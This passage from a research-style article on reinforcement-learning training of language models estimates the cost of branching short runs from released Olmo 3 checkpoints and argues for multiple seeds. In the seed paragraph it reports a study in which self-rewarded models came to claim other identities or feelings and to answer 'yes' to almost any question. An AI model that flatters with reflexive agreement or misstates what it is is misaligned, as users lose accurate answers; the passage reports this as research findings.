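Small runs can therefore show that an effect is possible, or refute a claim that RL always has a certain effect, more reliably than they can predict how often an effect will occur in a much larger model. Kou and colleagues say they did not test RL at the scale of the leading laboratories. Reflection AI's run for Beam produced more than 100 million rollouts, about 2,000 times as many as a small run of 100 steps with 512 rollouts per step.

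### The cost of branching from released checkpoints

Researchers can learn more by combining both approaches. They take checkpoints from a released run, start several short training runs from each, and change one thing at a time. Mao and colleagues did this with checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, and the same design would work within an RL run. If a behaviour appears between two checkpoints, researchers can restart from the earlier one with a different reward or seed and see whether it appears again.

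The Olmo 3 measurements give a rough estimate of the compute required. The 32B generator produced about 273,000 tokens per GPU-hour, and the trainer added 40% to the generator's time. The table assumes 100 steps with 512 answers each, and that a 7B model is faster than the 32B model in proportion to how much smaller it is. The last column is for a design with 24 branches, made up of four checkpoints, two reward types (correct and random), and three seeds.

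| Model and answer length | GPU-hours per branch | Cost per branch at $2 an hour | Cost of 24 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 800 tokens | 46 | $92 | $2,200 |
| 7B, 10,000 tokens | 570 | $1,150 | $28,000 |
| 32B, 10,000 tokens | 2,600 | $5,250 | $126,000 |

With short answers, such as those in the 1.5B run by Kou and colleagues, the whole design costs less than many university groups spend on a single computer. With long reasoning, 24 branches of the 7B model cost more than repeating its RL stage once, while 24 branches of the 32B model cost about a third less than its full run. These figures leave out trial runs and failed attempts, which made up most of the RL cost of Olmo 3. A group that reuses the published code and settings should need far fewer of these.

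Running fewer seeds to save money would be a mistake. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times, on the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own rewards. Zhong asked for the reward in one way in half of the runs and in another way in the rest. The original model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, some versions claimed to be other models or to have feelings, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Many also answered "yes" to almost any question, so their claims about feelings are little evidence that they have them. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and runs rewarded for correct answers should differ much less. Even so, changing only the seed made a large difference in the Olmo runs by Golechha and colleagues.

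Each set of branches also needs at least one that continues training with the original settings. A checkpoint that contains only the weights lacks the optimizer's running averages of recent updates, so restarting from it can disturb the first training steps. If the unchanged branch behaves differently from the original run, researchers know not to attribute that difference to a new reward.

The number of steps a new run needs depends on the question. The difference between the released Olmo run and the one by Kou and colleagues was clear after 200 steps, so two or three branches of that length would show whether a change to the recipe affects how often the model writes "wait". The switch from "Wait," to "Wait no" came between steps 1,000 and 1,900. A branch from the base model would have to run for most of those 1,900 steps, but one from the step-1,000 checkpoint would need at most 900, which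 would cost about $10,000 with answers of 10,000 tokens.
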